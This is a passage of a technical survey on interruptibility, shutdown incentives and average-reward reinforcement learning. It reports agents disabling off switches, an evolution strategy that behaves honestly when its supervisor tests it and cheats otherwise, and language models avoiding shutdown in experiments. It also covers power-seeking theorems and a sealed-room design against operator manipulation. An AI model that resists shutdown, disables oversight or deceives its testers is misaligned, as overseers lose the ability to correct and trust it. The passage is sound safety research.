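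In this model, Sarsa has two versions. Empirical Sarsa updates from the next action the agent carries out, while virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, updates from an action drawn from the agent's policy. Both are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning and is unaffected by interruptions. Whether interruptions affect what a learner converges to depends on the equation that its estimates satisfy in the end.

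Policy-search methods such as evolution strategies try out many policies and keep those that get the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that methods which simply maximise total reward will, if they succeed, take interruptions fully into account, so they would need some modification to be safely interruptible.

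Langlois and Everitt ran four learners on three episodic tasks. One was the off-switch corridor. In another, also from Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. In the third, the agent does a job either in simulation or in reality. Doing the job honestly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either case. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw in that test, the supervisor forces it to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

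| | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats in both places |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats in both places |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Honest in simulation, cheats in reality |

The evolution strategy earned the most reward by deceiving the supervisor. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept getting caught, and Langlois and Everitt argue that this may make them preferable, because it exposes the flaw in the reward. The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring changes to one's actions, since a learner that ignores interruptions also ignores damage to itself. A designer who can distinguish interruptions from damage can record the executed action for interruptions and the intended action for damage,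 so that the learner treats only the damage as part of its environment.

Empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* describes a state with three actions. The first is worth 2, the second is worth −2, and the third pays 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy always picks the third, the supervisor substitutes the second. If the policy picks the third with any lower probability, the third has the highest value, so the agent should always pick it. But once it does, the value of the third drops to −0.8 and the first becomes best, so no policy is consistent with its own action values.

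### When control returns to an agent with memory

A policy that depends only on the current state can resume as soon as the agent observes that state. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to agents that also rely on memory. In its simulations, a drone flies through traffic using a neural network that keeps a running summary of past observations. Another controller steers the drone for some steps, and then the network takes over again.

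They ran each flight with and without the override. In one set of tests, a single 20-step override made an otherwise successful flight fail in 48% of pairs, compared with about 30% for four five-step overrides. Copying the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown undisturbed raised collisions by 4.6%, so part of the damage was in the memory itself. Wiping the memory when control returned also made collisions more frequent, because it erased useful information. In networks that received a signal showing when another controller had overridden them, collisions after control returned fell from 15% to between 4% and 6%.

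During training, Conrad and colleagues left overridden steps out of the policy's direct reward signal but kept them in its value estimates. Those estimates therefore include the effects of interruptions, which could give an agent a reason to avoid places where overrides are likely. The drone had little opportunity to learn to avoid such places because the overrides came at random times.

### Continuing in a simulation

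In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the learner. When the operator presses the button, software disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same task. The operator steers the real robot while the agent keeps earning reward in the simulation.

The simulation replaces the reward the agent would have missed during the interruption, but the agent could still lose reward by resuming in a worse place. Riedl and Harrison therefore return control in two phases. First, a copy of the agent that no longer learns controls the real robot as it resumes its task, while the original continues to learn in the simulation. When the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

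They tested this with Q-learning on a small grid, in trials of 1,000 steps. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a goal cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere.

| | Reward per trial | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation with two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
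| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The 9,967 in the fourth row includes simulated reward. The real robot spent 263 steps away from the goal, either under remote control or on its way back. At 11 points lost per step, it would have earned about 7,100 from the real task. With an immediate return, the agent observed some of this loss. That was not enough to make it disable the button in this layout, but it disabled the button every time after Riedl and Harrison moved it and removed the penalty for being off the goal. With the two-phase return, the agent left the button alone even after those changes.

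The third row seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong, since a Q-learning agent learned to disable its button. The most likely explanation is that remote control was treated as part of the agent's environment, and the forced moves were not recorded as the agent's own actions. Riedl and Harrison object that the schedule for $\theta$ has to be found by experiment, though Orseau and Armstrong give two explicit schedules for finite communicating processes. Riedl and Harrison's own method has no proof. It needs a simulation in which the task is neither easier nor harder than in reality, or the agent may learn to seek or avoid the button. It also fails if the agent can inspect and change its own wiring.

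### Deleting the interrupted steps

When several agents learn together, interruptions can lead even Q-learning to the wrong behavior. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, who is in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely because Adam then never brakes and slows it down.

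When several agents learn at once, there may be no single optimal policy to compare them with. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace optimality with two conditions. The agents must keep exploring forever, and the probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, state and action, must not depend on $\theta$. Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent sees all the others' actions, but not if each agent sees only its own. Suppose two agents earn 1 point each when they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and an operator often forces the second agent to choose 1. The first agent can't see the second agent's choices, so it learns only that choosing 0 rarely earns a point.

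They tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted, and delete those steps from the data. They prove that the remaining steps give each agent the same transition probabilities as it would have without interruptions. Exploration still requires $\theta$ to stay below 1. They say $\theta$ could rise faster in practice than in the proofs, which allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

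Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that removing interrupted histories "is also likely to introduce a bias". They cite an example from a short online post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent can take action *b*, which gives an average reward of 1/2 on the next step, or action *a*, which leads to either a bad state or a good one and is worth 1/3 on average. An operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and the designer deletes the whole episode. The remaining data contain only the good outcomes of *a*, which are worth 2/3, so the agent now prefers *a* and is interrupted more often.

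The two results are compatible because they concern different deletions. El Mhamdi and colleagues remove only the steps on which someone overrode an agent, and whether a step is overridden doesn't depend on where it leads. The move into the bad state stays in the data. The post's designer also removes that move, because of what happened after it. El Mhamdi and colleagues similarly warn in their appendix that if every transition into some state is deleted, the agent will learn as if it could never reach that state.

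A continuing task has no episodes to delete, so the designer has to decide how far back to remove data after an interruption. Removing only the overridden steps is safe under the theorem's assumptions. Also removing the seconds before the operator reached for the button would delete the bad outcomes that prompted the interruption, so the agent would overestimate the value of the actions that led to them.

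## Permanent shutdown as an endless loop

The warehouse robot had a known reward function, and being switched off always gave zero reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal policies do across many possible reward functions. They call any state where the agent can stay for ever a 1-cycle, so permanent shutdown is a 1-cycle with no exit. A reward function can give this state any reward, high or low, and the agent then receives it at every step. Some reward functions therefore make shutdown the best outcome, but Turner and colleagues proved that under average reward, such reward functions tend to be in the minority.

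### Counting the loops

An average-reward agent's score depends only on how it divides its time in the long run. The recurrent state distribution of a policy gives the long-run share of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the agent spends in each state $s$. If $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, the average reward is

$$r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R(s).$$

An agent that stays in one state forever has a share of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. An agent that alternates between two states has a share of ½ in each.

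In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can never go back. Each room has two states past its entrance. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state, A or B. In the left room, it can stay in C, but from D it has to return to C. Suppose A, B, C, D and shutdown have the rewards 1 to 5 in some order. We can count in how many of the 120 possible orders each of the three options offers the highest average reward.

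| Region | Best long-run options | Orders in which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Right room | Stay in A or stay in B | 56 |
| Left room | Stay in C, or alternate between C and D | 30 |
| Shutdown | Stay off | 28 |
| Tie for first place | | 6 |

Shutdown is best in 23% of the orders. These are the 24 orders in which its reward is 5, plus four in which its reward is 4, D's is 5, and C's is so low that alternating between C and D averages less than 4. Adding loops lowers the share. If there are $k$ 1-cycles including shutdown, each is equally likely to have the highest reward among them, so shutdown is strictly best in at most $1/k$ of the orders.

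Theorem 6.13 in the paper compares two sets of long-run options. It applies when swapping the names of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and no other option worth considering uses the same states. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The proof takes each order in which shutdown is better than the right room and exchanges the rewards of shutdown and A, which makes the right room better than shutdown. Different orders remain different after the exchange, so the right room must be better in at least as many orders as shutdown is.

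Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single loop. Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle if the agent can reach at least one other, whether the given 1-cycle is shutdown or idling in the middle of a room. A robot can pass through the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, but it can never leave the shutdown state, so tending not to end up in shutdown means tending not to enter it at all.

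The corollary relies on average reward because discounting also counts rewards received on the way to a loop. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives 0. A discounting agent prefers shutdown to the left room if the 0 is at the room's entrance or in C. It prefers the left room only if the 0 is on shutdown, so it prefers shutdown under more permutations. Under average reward the entrance doesn't matter, and the comparison is a draw. Ties aside, the difference disappears once γ passes the Blackwell threshold for the rewards in question.

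Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so that any state may carry any reward. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. Moving left means immediate death, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so most permutations of any reward function favour another direction. However, each final position is a separate state, so some of these other outcomes may be later deaths. The argument therefore gives the player a reason to avoid immediate death, but not necessarily to avoid dying later.

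### From optimal policies to trained agents

In these results, "most" refers to a count over permutations of a reward function, each weighted equally. Real designers do not choose rewards this way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that avoids bad incentives. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats his argument as a caution against applying the theorem to such policies.

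Two later papers try to narrow the gap. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the argument to non-optimal decision procedures that are "retargetable", which roughly means that permuting the rewards can redirect their choices. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down or carry on, but cannot return to any state it saw in training. Its training rewards do not constrain the rewards its goal assigns to the new states, so every permutation of those rewards is equally consistent with its training.

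If the agent can reach $n$ states that it can keep revisiting, and γ is high enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the permitted goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states the bound is three quarters, consistent with the $1/k$ limit for four loops. But Krakovna and Kramar let the shutdown state give reward only once. At γ = 0.99, staying in a neighbouring state is worth about 100 times its reward, so shutdown would need roughly 100 times as much reward to compete. Both models call shutdown a terminal state, but the incentive to avoid it depends heavily on whether that state gives reward once or forever.

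Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal at random from all those consistent with it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned about theft in general, so it is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. An agent could likewise apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among their simplifying assumptions, so the theorem is only as convincing as the case for treating the new state as entirely unfamiliar.

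Experiments provide more direct evidence about trained systems. In a test described by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow it, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested. These results concern models released in 2025 and a harmless task. They also show that the wording of an instruction can completely change the outcome, which a count over reward functions cannot capture.

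### How many states count as being off

The share of reward functions under which shutdown is best also depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. Suppose shutdown always pays 0, as in the warehouse, and there are three other 1-cycles, each equally likely to have a positive or a negative reward. Shutdown is then best with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4. If no reward can be negative, shutdown is never strictly best.

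In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) changes the model more radically by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If we add a Dreamland of 96 states to the two rooms, the highest of the 100 rewards falls inside it in 96% of permutations. By the same counting argument, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland and staying there.

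Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would stay out because they see that its states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

One reply is to count only the outcomes that an agent's goals distinguish. An agent that doesn't care which sheep it is counting has one outcome inside Dreamland and many outside, so shutdown is again a minority of the outcomes. But this requires an assumption, not included in the theorem, about which differences the agent cares about. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts final outcomes this way, using decision trees and randomly generated goals. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.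 Predictions are more reliable when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad also objects to the counting because an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. A person who helps an old woman across the street could have valued robbing her instead, but their upbringing made that unlikely, and inventing more crimes they could commit does not make it more likely. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to forecast how a well-trained agent will behave. It does not remove the warehouse robot's incentive to avoid permanent shutdown, because that incentive came from a single known reward function.

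### From staying on to taking resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. In the limit of no discounting, their formal measure of a state's power is the best average reward available from that state, averaged over reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 in shutdown, 7/12 inside the left room and 2/3 inside the right room. The measure is not defined in terms of resources or control over people.

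Power in this sense is also not always worth seeking. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one direction leads to more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3, but is optimal with a probability of only one third, so it is the wrong choice for most reward functions.

Thorstad argues that even if an agent would avoid shutdown, it takes a separate argument to show that it would disempower humanity. An agent might keep its options open so that it can help people or save whales. It could also keep its options open without taking everything, and Thorstad cites an argument by Gallow that disempowering humans could remove options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The critique succeeds on this point, because although avoiding shutdown could lead an agent to take control of whatever might switch it off, whether it would do so depends on its environment and goals. Turner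 and colleagues themselves write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### A room where opening the door ends the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a related worry, that a capable agent might seize control of its own reward. Their solution is to ensure that nothing the agent does to the outside world can bring it reward before its episode ends. The agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode finishes before the door opens, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

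BoMAI learns from all its past episodes but chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current one. It can affect the outside world only after that episode ends, when it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step. After 40 steps, the agent could trick the operator into leaving and setting up something outside that would later secure a reward of 1 per step. But opening the door would end the episode, so the agent would lose 60 × 0.6 = 36 points, and the later gains would not factor into its choice. The agent still has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the time limit, so the design restricts its incentives to the room without making it indifferent to being stopped.

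The agent must also believe that the boundary holds. The rewards are stored in a computer's memory, and someone could alter them after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered them, the agent's experience fits two models equally well. In the first, its reward is what the operator entered, and in the second it is whatever the memory ends up containing. An agent that accepted the second model could have a reason to influence the outside world.

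Cohen and colleagues therefore give models a lower starting probability the more memory they need to predict events within an episode. A model with $\ell$ memory cells for this purpose has a starting probability proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where β is between 0 and 1. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward needs more memory than the true model of the room. Under that assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models for good approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also penalises the number of internal states a model has, because these could serve as extra memory.

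The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that successful neural networks tended to be wider when the task had more state variables. But for two versions of the same walking task, each with 24 variables, the networks had widths of 400 and 1,600, so difficulty matters as well as the number of variables. The guarantee holds only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, before then, the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to weigh a vast range of possible models of the whole world.

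A continuing task cannot provide this protection, because rewards never stop counting. In such a task, the agent that tricked its operator would recover the 36 points in 90 steps, at 0.4 extra per step. As in the warehouse, an average-reward agent would accept any finite loss for a permanently higher rate. A discounting agent would accept this loss if $\gamma^{60}$ exceeded 0.6, which requires a γ above about 0.9915. A lower γ would rule out this plan but not a quicker one, and it would also make the agent neglect slow but useful work. Resetting the room every 100 steps would not help if the learner kept counting reward across the reset.

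## Learning a rate of reward, from R-learning to reward centering

The average-reward agents in the warehouse and in Turner and colleagues' rooms already had the long-run rate of every option. A learner has to estimate its rate from experience while its behaviour is still changing, and errors in that estimate carry over into every value it learns. How an interruption changes the estimate depends on the estimation method.

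### R-learning puts a price on time

Schwartz (1993) argued in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* that researchers discount rewards out of neither desire nor necessity, and proposed R-learning as an alternative. A companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (Schwartz, 1993), sets out the steps of R-learning.

R-learning keeps a table of action values, like Q-learning, and one extra number $\rho$, its estimate of the average reward. Suppose action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$. The agent moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards

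$$r - \rho + \max_b Q(s',b).$$

Then, only if $a$ was the action with the highest estimated value in $s$, it moves $\rho$ part of the way towards

$$r + \max_b Q(s',b) - \max_b Q(s,b).$$

R-learning removes $\gamma$ from Q-learning's target for the action value and subtracts $\rho$. Q-learning needs $\gamma$ to keep its values from growing without limit, but R-learning doesn't, because rewards average zero once the agent has subtracted their mean. The restriction on updating $\rho$ keeps exploratory mistakes from lowering the estimate.

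Every step now subtracts $\rho$ from the agent's return, so an agent that wastes a step loses what it would normally have earned in that time. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a one-step delay reduces the value of the reward that follows by only 1%, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

Discounted values also take a long time to climb from zero to their final level, and some climb faster than others. Schwartz tested this with two loops. The shorter loop gave less reward per step, but its values rose sooner, so Q-learning chose it for a long time. R-learning learned about seven times as fast as Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and more than forty times as fast as Q-learning with γ = 0.999. But in another task, where Schwartz raised every reward by 100, R-learning stalled at first while $\rho$ climbed from 0 to 101.

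Q-learning is a special case of R-learning. As in the warehouse, a constant chance $1-\gamma$ of permanent shutdown per step has the same effect as discounting by $\gamma$, and it makes the average reward 0. Then $\rho$ drops out of R-learning's target, which becomes Q-learning's target, $r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$.

Schwartz had no proof that R-learning converges. The section *Model-free Learning With Average Reward* in a 1996 survey reported that R-learning seemed to have convergence problems in some tasks, though several researchers preferred it because average reward was closer to what they wanted to maximise. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, a review from the same year, Mahadevan compared several algorithms and concluded that estimating the average reward independently of the values was crucial to their convergence.

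### Differential Q-learning by hand

RVI Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced around 2000, did come with a proof. Instead of $\rho$, it subtracts a reference value, such as the current estimate for one chosen state and action. Wan and colleagues tested it on a queue for ten servers, where the agent accepts or rejects customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They tried each of the 88 state-action pairs as the reference. Pairs that occur often under a good policy worked well, while rare ones, such as those with all ten servers free, worked badly. A designer would therefore need to know much of the solution already to choose a good reference.

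Their own algorithm, differential Q-learning, needs no reference. After each step it calculates an error and uses it twice:

$$\delta = r - \bar R + \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta$$

The top line is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better the step turned out than the old estimate. It equals the reward minus the estimated average rate, plus the value of the new state, minus the old value of the action. The middle line corrects that action's value. The bottom line corrects the rate estimate $\bar R$ in the same direction, and the positive constant $\eta$ sets how fast it moves. If steps keep turning out better than estimated, the rate estimate is probably too low.

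In dry weather, the warehouse robot can sort inside for a reward of 0.6 or go out for 0. Once outside, it can carry a box for 1 or, in this version, come back in for 0, which makes the process communicating. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$.

| Action | Error δ | New value of the action | New rate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 0.6 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
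| Go out | 0 − 0.06 + 0 − 0 = −0.06 | −0.006 | 0.054 |
| Carry | 1 − 0.054 + 0 − 0 = 0.946 | 0.0946 | 0.1486 |
| Carry | 1 − 0.1486 + 0.0946 − 0.0946 = 0.8514 | 0.1797 | 0.2337 |

In the last row the robot stays in the same state, so the two values cancel and the error is $1 - \bar R$. If the robot keeps carrying, the estimate keeps changing until it reaches 1, the reward rate of the best policy.

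The rate estimate in the table always equals the sum of the action values, because each update adds the same amount to both. In general, $\bar R$ equals $\eta$ times that sum plus a constant set by the starting estimates. Wan and colleagues used this identity to merge the two updates into one, and extended the convergence proof for RVI Q-learning to cover the merged update.

With enough exploration and shrinking step sizes, the robot's estimates would settle at 1.35 for carrying, 0.35 for going out, −0.05 for sorting and −0.65 for coming in. Being outside is worth 1 more than being inside, which matches the differential values of 0 and −1 calculated earlier. The extra 1.35 in both depends on the starting estimates and does not affect the robot's choices. Wan and colleagues also give a version that removes it by learning the average of the values, just as $\bar R$ estimates the average of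 the rewards.

The proof requires a communicating process whose optimality equation determines the action values up to a constant. The step sizes must shrink suitably, and the agent must update every action in every state infinitely often, with none updated vanishingly rarely compared with the others. In the queueing task, the algorithm reached about 2.6 points per step while still choosing at random 10% of the time. Accepting everyone earned 2.2, and the best possible was close to 2.7.

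A simpler way to estimate the rate is a moving average of the observed rewards:

$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(r - \bar R).$$

A moving average of rewards measures the policy that generated the data, which may not be the one the agent is learning about. In the two-loop task from the opening section, going left averages a reward of 0.2 per step and going right 0.4. If an agent goes left 90% of the time, the moving average settles at 0.22. Wan and colleagues used data from such an agent to evaluate a policy that chooses left and right equally often. Their value-based method weights each error by how much more likely the action is under the evaluated policy than under the one that generated the data. Its estimate reached the evaluated policy's true rate of 0.3.

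### Does discounting define a best policy?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting on more basic grounds in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Their argument concerns continuing tasks with function approximation, where the agent uses a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, instead of a table. Such a formula usually cannot represent every policy.

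Under the standard definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can represent every policy, but when it can represent only some, each may be better in some states and worse in others.

Suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B but cannot tell them apart, so it has to use the same setting in both. Setting X earns 1 in room A and nothing in room B. Setting Y earns nothing in room A and 1.2 in room B. At γ = 0.5 the scores are:

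| | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting X | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Setting Y | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.6 |

X is better from A and Y is better from B. Switching between them at random gives values in between, so no available policy is best from both rooms.

To get a single ranking, we have to decide how much each state counts. We could count only the state where the agent starts, but Naik and colleagues object that this gives undue weight to the beginning of a task that never ends, and the agent may never see its starting state again. We could instead weight states by the share of time the agent spends in them. Then $\gamma$ drops out of the ranking. A state's discounted value is its expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so the time-weighted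 average value $\bar V$ satisfies

$$\bar V = r(\pi) + \gamma \bar V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar V = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, the average values are 1 for X and 1.2 for Y, twice their average rewards. Any other $\gamma$ would still multiply both average rewards by the same number, so Y would stay ahead. Naik and colleagues credit section 10.4 of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, with the conclusion that $\gamma$ is then a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the goal.

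Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 doesn't fix the problem with discounting either, because the Blackwell threshold is unknown in advance and most algorithms become less stable as $\gamma$ rises.

Q-learning can still fail to maximise average reward, depending on its discount factor. It picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without weighting states by how much time the agent spends in them, so its choice in the two-loop task depends on $\gamma$. Naik and colleagues warn against carrying such algorithms over from episodic tasks merely because the discounted sums are finite.

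The argument is convincing for a system such as a data centre's cooling, which should run well indefinitely and whose first hour hardly matters. It is weaker for the warehouse robot with a 10% risk of permanent shutdown at each step. That robot's expected total reward from its starting state is a well-defined score that can rank any set of policies, and it equals a discounted value with γ = 0.9. Early rewards deserve extra weight because the robot may not last long. Naik and colleagues accept that fixed weightings of states could be useful in some applications, but treat them as an extension of the usual problem.

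Keeping $\gamma$ can also be useful in practice when the goal is average reward. A lower $\gamma$ shortens the horizon, which can speed up learning when the agent still knows little. Naik and colleagues take this approach in their 2024 paper on reward centering, with average reward as the goal and $\gamma$ as an adjustable setting.

### Taking the average out of discounted values

Reward centering relies on the split of discounted value from the opening section, which is easy to derive. Write each reward as the average reward plus a deviation from it. The averages contribute $r(\pi)(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, the same in every state. The deviations contribute

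$$\tilde v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(R_{t+k+1} - r(\pi)\bigr)\,\middle|\,S_t = s\right],$$

which Naik and colleagues call the centered discounted value. It approaches the differential value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the difference between the two is the error term in the earlier formula.

Their example is a loop through states A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two moves give 0, so the average reward is 1 per step.

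| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Centered, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centered, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Differential | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the ordinary values are about 101, 99 and 100. Centering removes the large constant that can hide the differential values, leaving values almost equal to them.

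The agent learns the centered values by subtracting its estimate of the reward rate, $\bar R$, from each reward and otherwise learning as usual. For Q-learning, the target becomes $r - \bar R + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$. Naik and colleagues offer two ways to learn $\bar R$. Simple centering takes a moving average of the rewards, while value-based centering updates the estimate using the temporal-difference error, as in differential Q-learning. In the queueing task at γ = 0.999, value-based centering reduced typical learned values from about 1,434 to 0.5.

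They compared the two estimates on a row of seven states, where moving left or right at random earns an average of 0.25 per step. They estimated the values of this random policy from data collected by a policy that went right 70% of the time. The moving average settled at around 0.5, while the value-based estimate stayed much closer to 0.25. If the rate estimate is too high by $k$, every value ends up too low by $k/(1-\gamma)$, which is 25 for this error at γ = 0.99. This does not change the ranking of actions, but it brings back the large constant and slows learning.

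Centering also makes it easier to change $\gamma$ during training. The agent can estimate the ordinary value at a new discount factor $\gamma'$ by adding $\bar R/(1-\gamma')$ to its current centered value, then refine the estimate with a little more experience.

The method does not carry over to episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, which ends the episode. Subtracting the average makes every reward 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to reach the goal. In a continuing task, subtracting a constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as with the warehouse robot's running costs.

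### When the values come from a neural network

Average-reward soft actor-critic (Adamczyk et al., 2025) adapts a popular off-policy algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their values. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) cite it as a method that estimates the reward rate from observed rewards. They investigate why estimating the rate from value errors instead is often unstable in deep networks.

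They distinguish two quantities that are both called temporal-difference error. The explicit error is the target minus the network's prediction, as in the line for $\delta$ above. The implicit error is the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the step size. In a table the two are equal, because an update moves one entry by exactly $\alpha\delta$. In a network, an update changes weights that many predictions share, so a prediction can move by much more or less than $\alpha\delta$.

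The simplest case is a linear model, which predicts a value by multiplying a list of features $x$ by adjustable weights. Updating on a single step gives

$$\delta_{\text{implicit}} = \delta_{\text{explicit}} \times \lVert x \rVert^2.$$

If the squared length of the feature vector is 4, an explicit error of 0.5 changes the prediction as much as an error of 2 would in a table.

The identity in the warehouse example means that, in a table, the rate estimate rises and falls with the sum of the action values, so it stays bounded as long as they do. Rojas and Lee point out that the convergence proof for differential Q-learning relies on the implicit error. A network that updates its rate with the explicit error loses this link, and the discrepancies accumulate over successive updates.

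In the video game Breakout, rate estimates based on the explicit error could diverge. Using the implicit error made them much more stable and improved scores early in training. With reward centering in Pong, the explicit error was also stable, but the implicit error still gave better scores. Each result comes from a single game with four to eight runs, and Rojas and Lee say there may be other causes of instability.

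Theory for fixed policies has also moved closer to practice. Blaser, Wang and Zhang, in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, note that earlier convergence proofs required a separate step-size schedule for each state, based on how often the agent had visited it. Practitioners don't use such schedules, and the new proof doesn't require them.

### Long actions and permanent off states

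A shutdown often lasts many steps, so it may be natural to record it as one long action. More generally, an option is a small policy with a rule for when to stop, such as "drive to the dock". Wan, Naik and Sutton extended average-reward learning to options in a later paper. An option that earns total reward $G$ over $\tau$ steps has the error

$$\delta = G - \bar R\,\tau + \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a),$$

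so the agent pays the going rate for each step the option takes. Their paper also covers "option-interrupting behavior", but there the agent itself drops an option early and nobody overrides it.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proved the first bounds on how fast this kind of Q-learning converges. The expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of iterations. The algorithms update every state and option at once, so they require a simulator rather than a single stream of experience.

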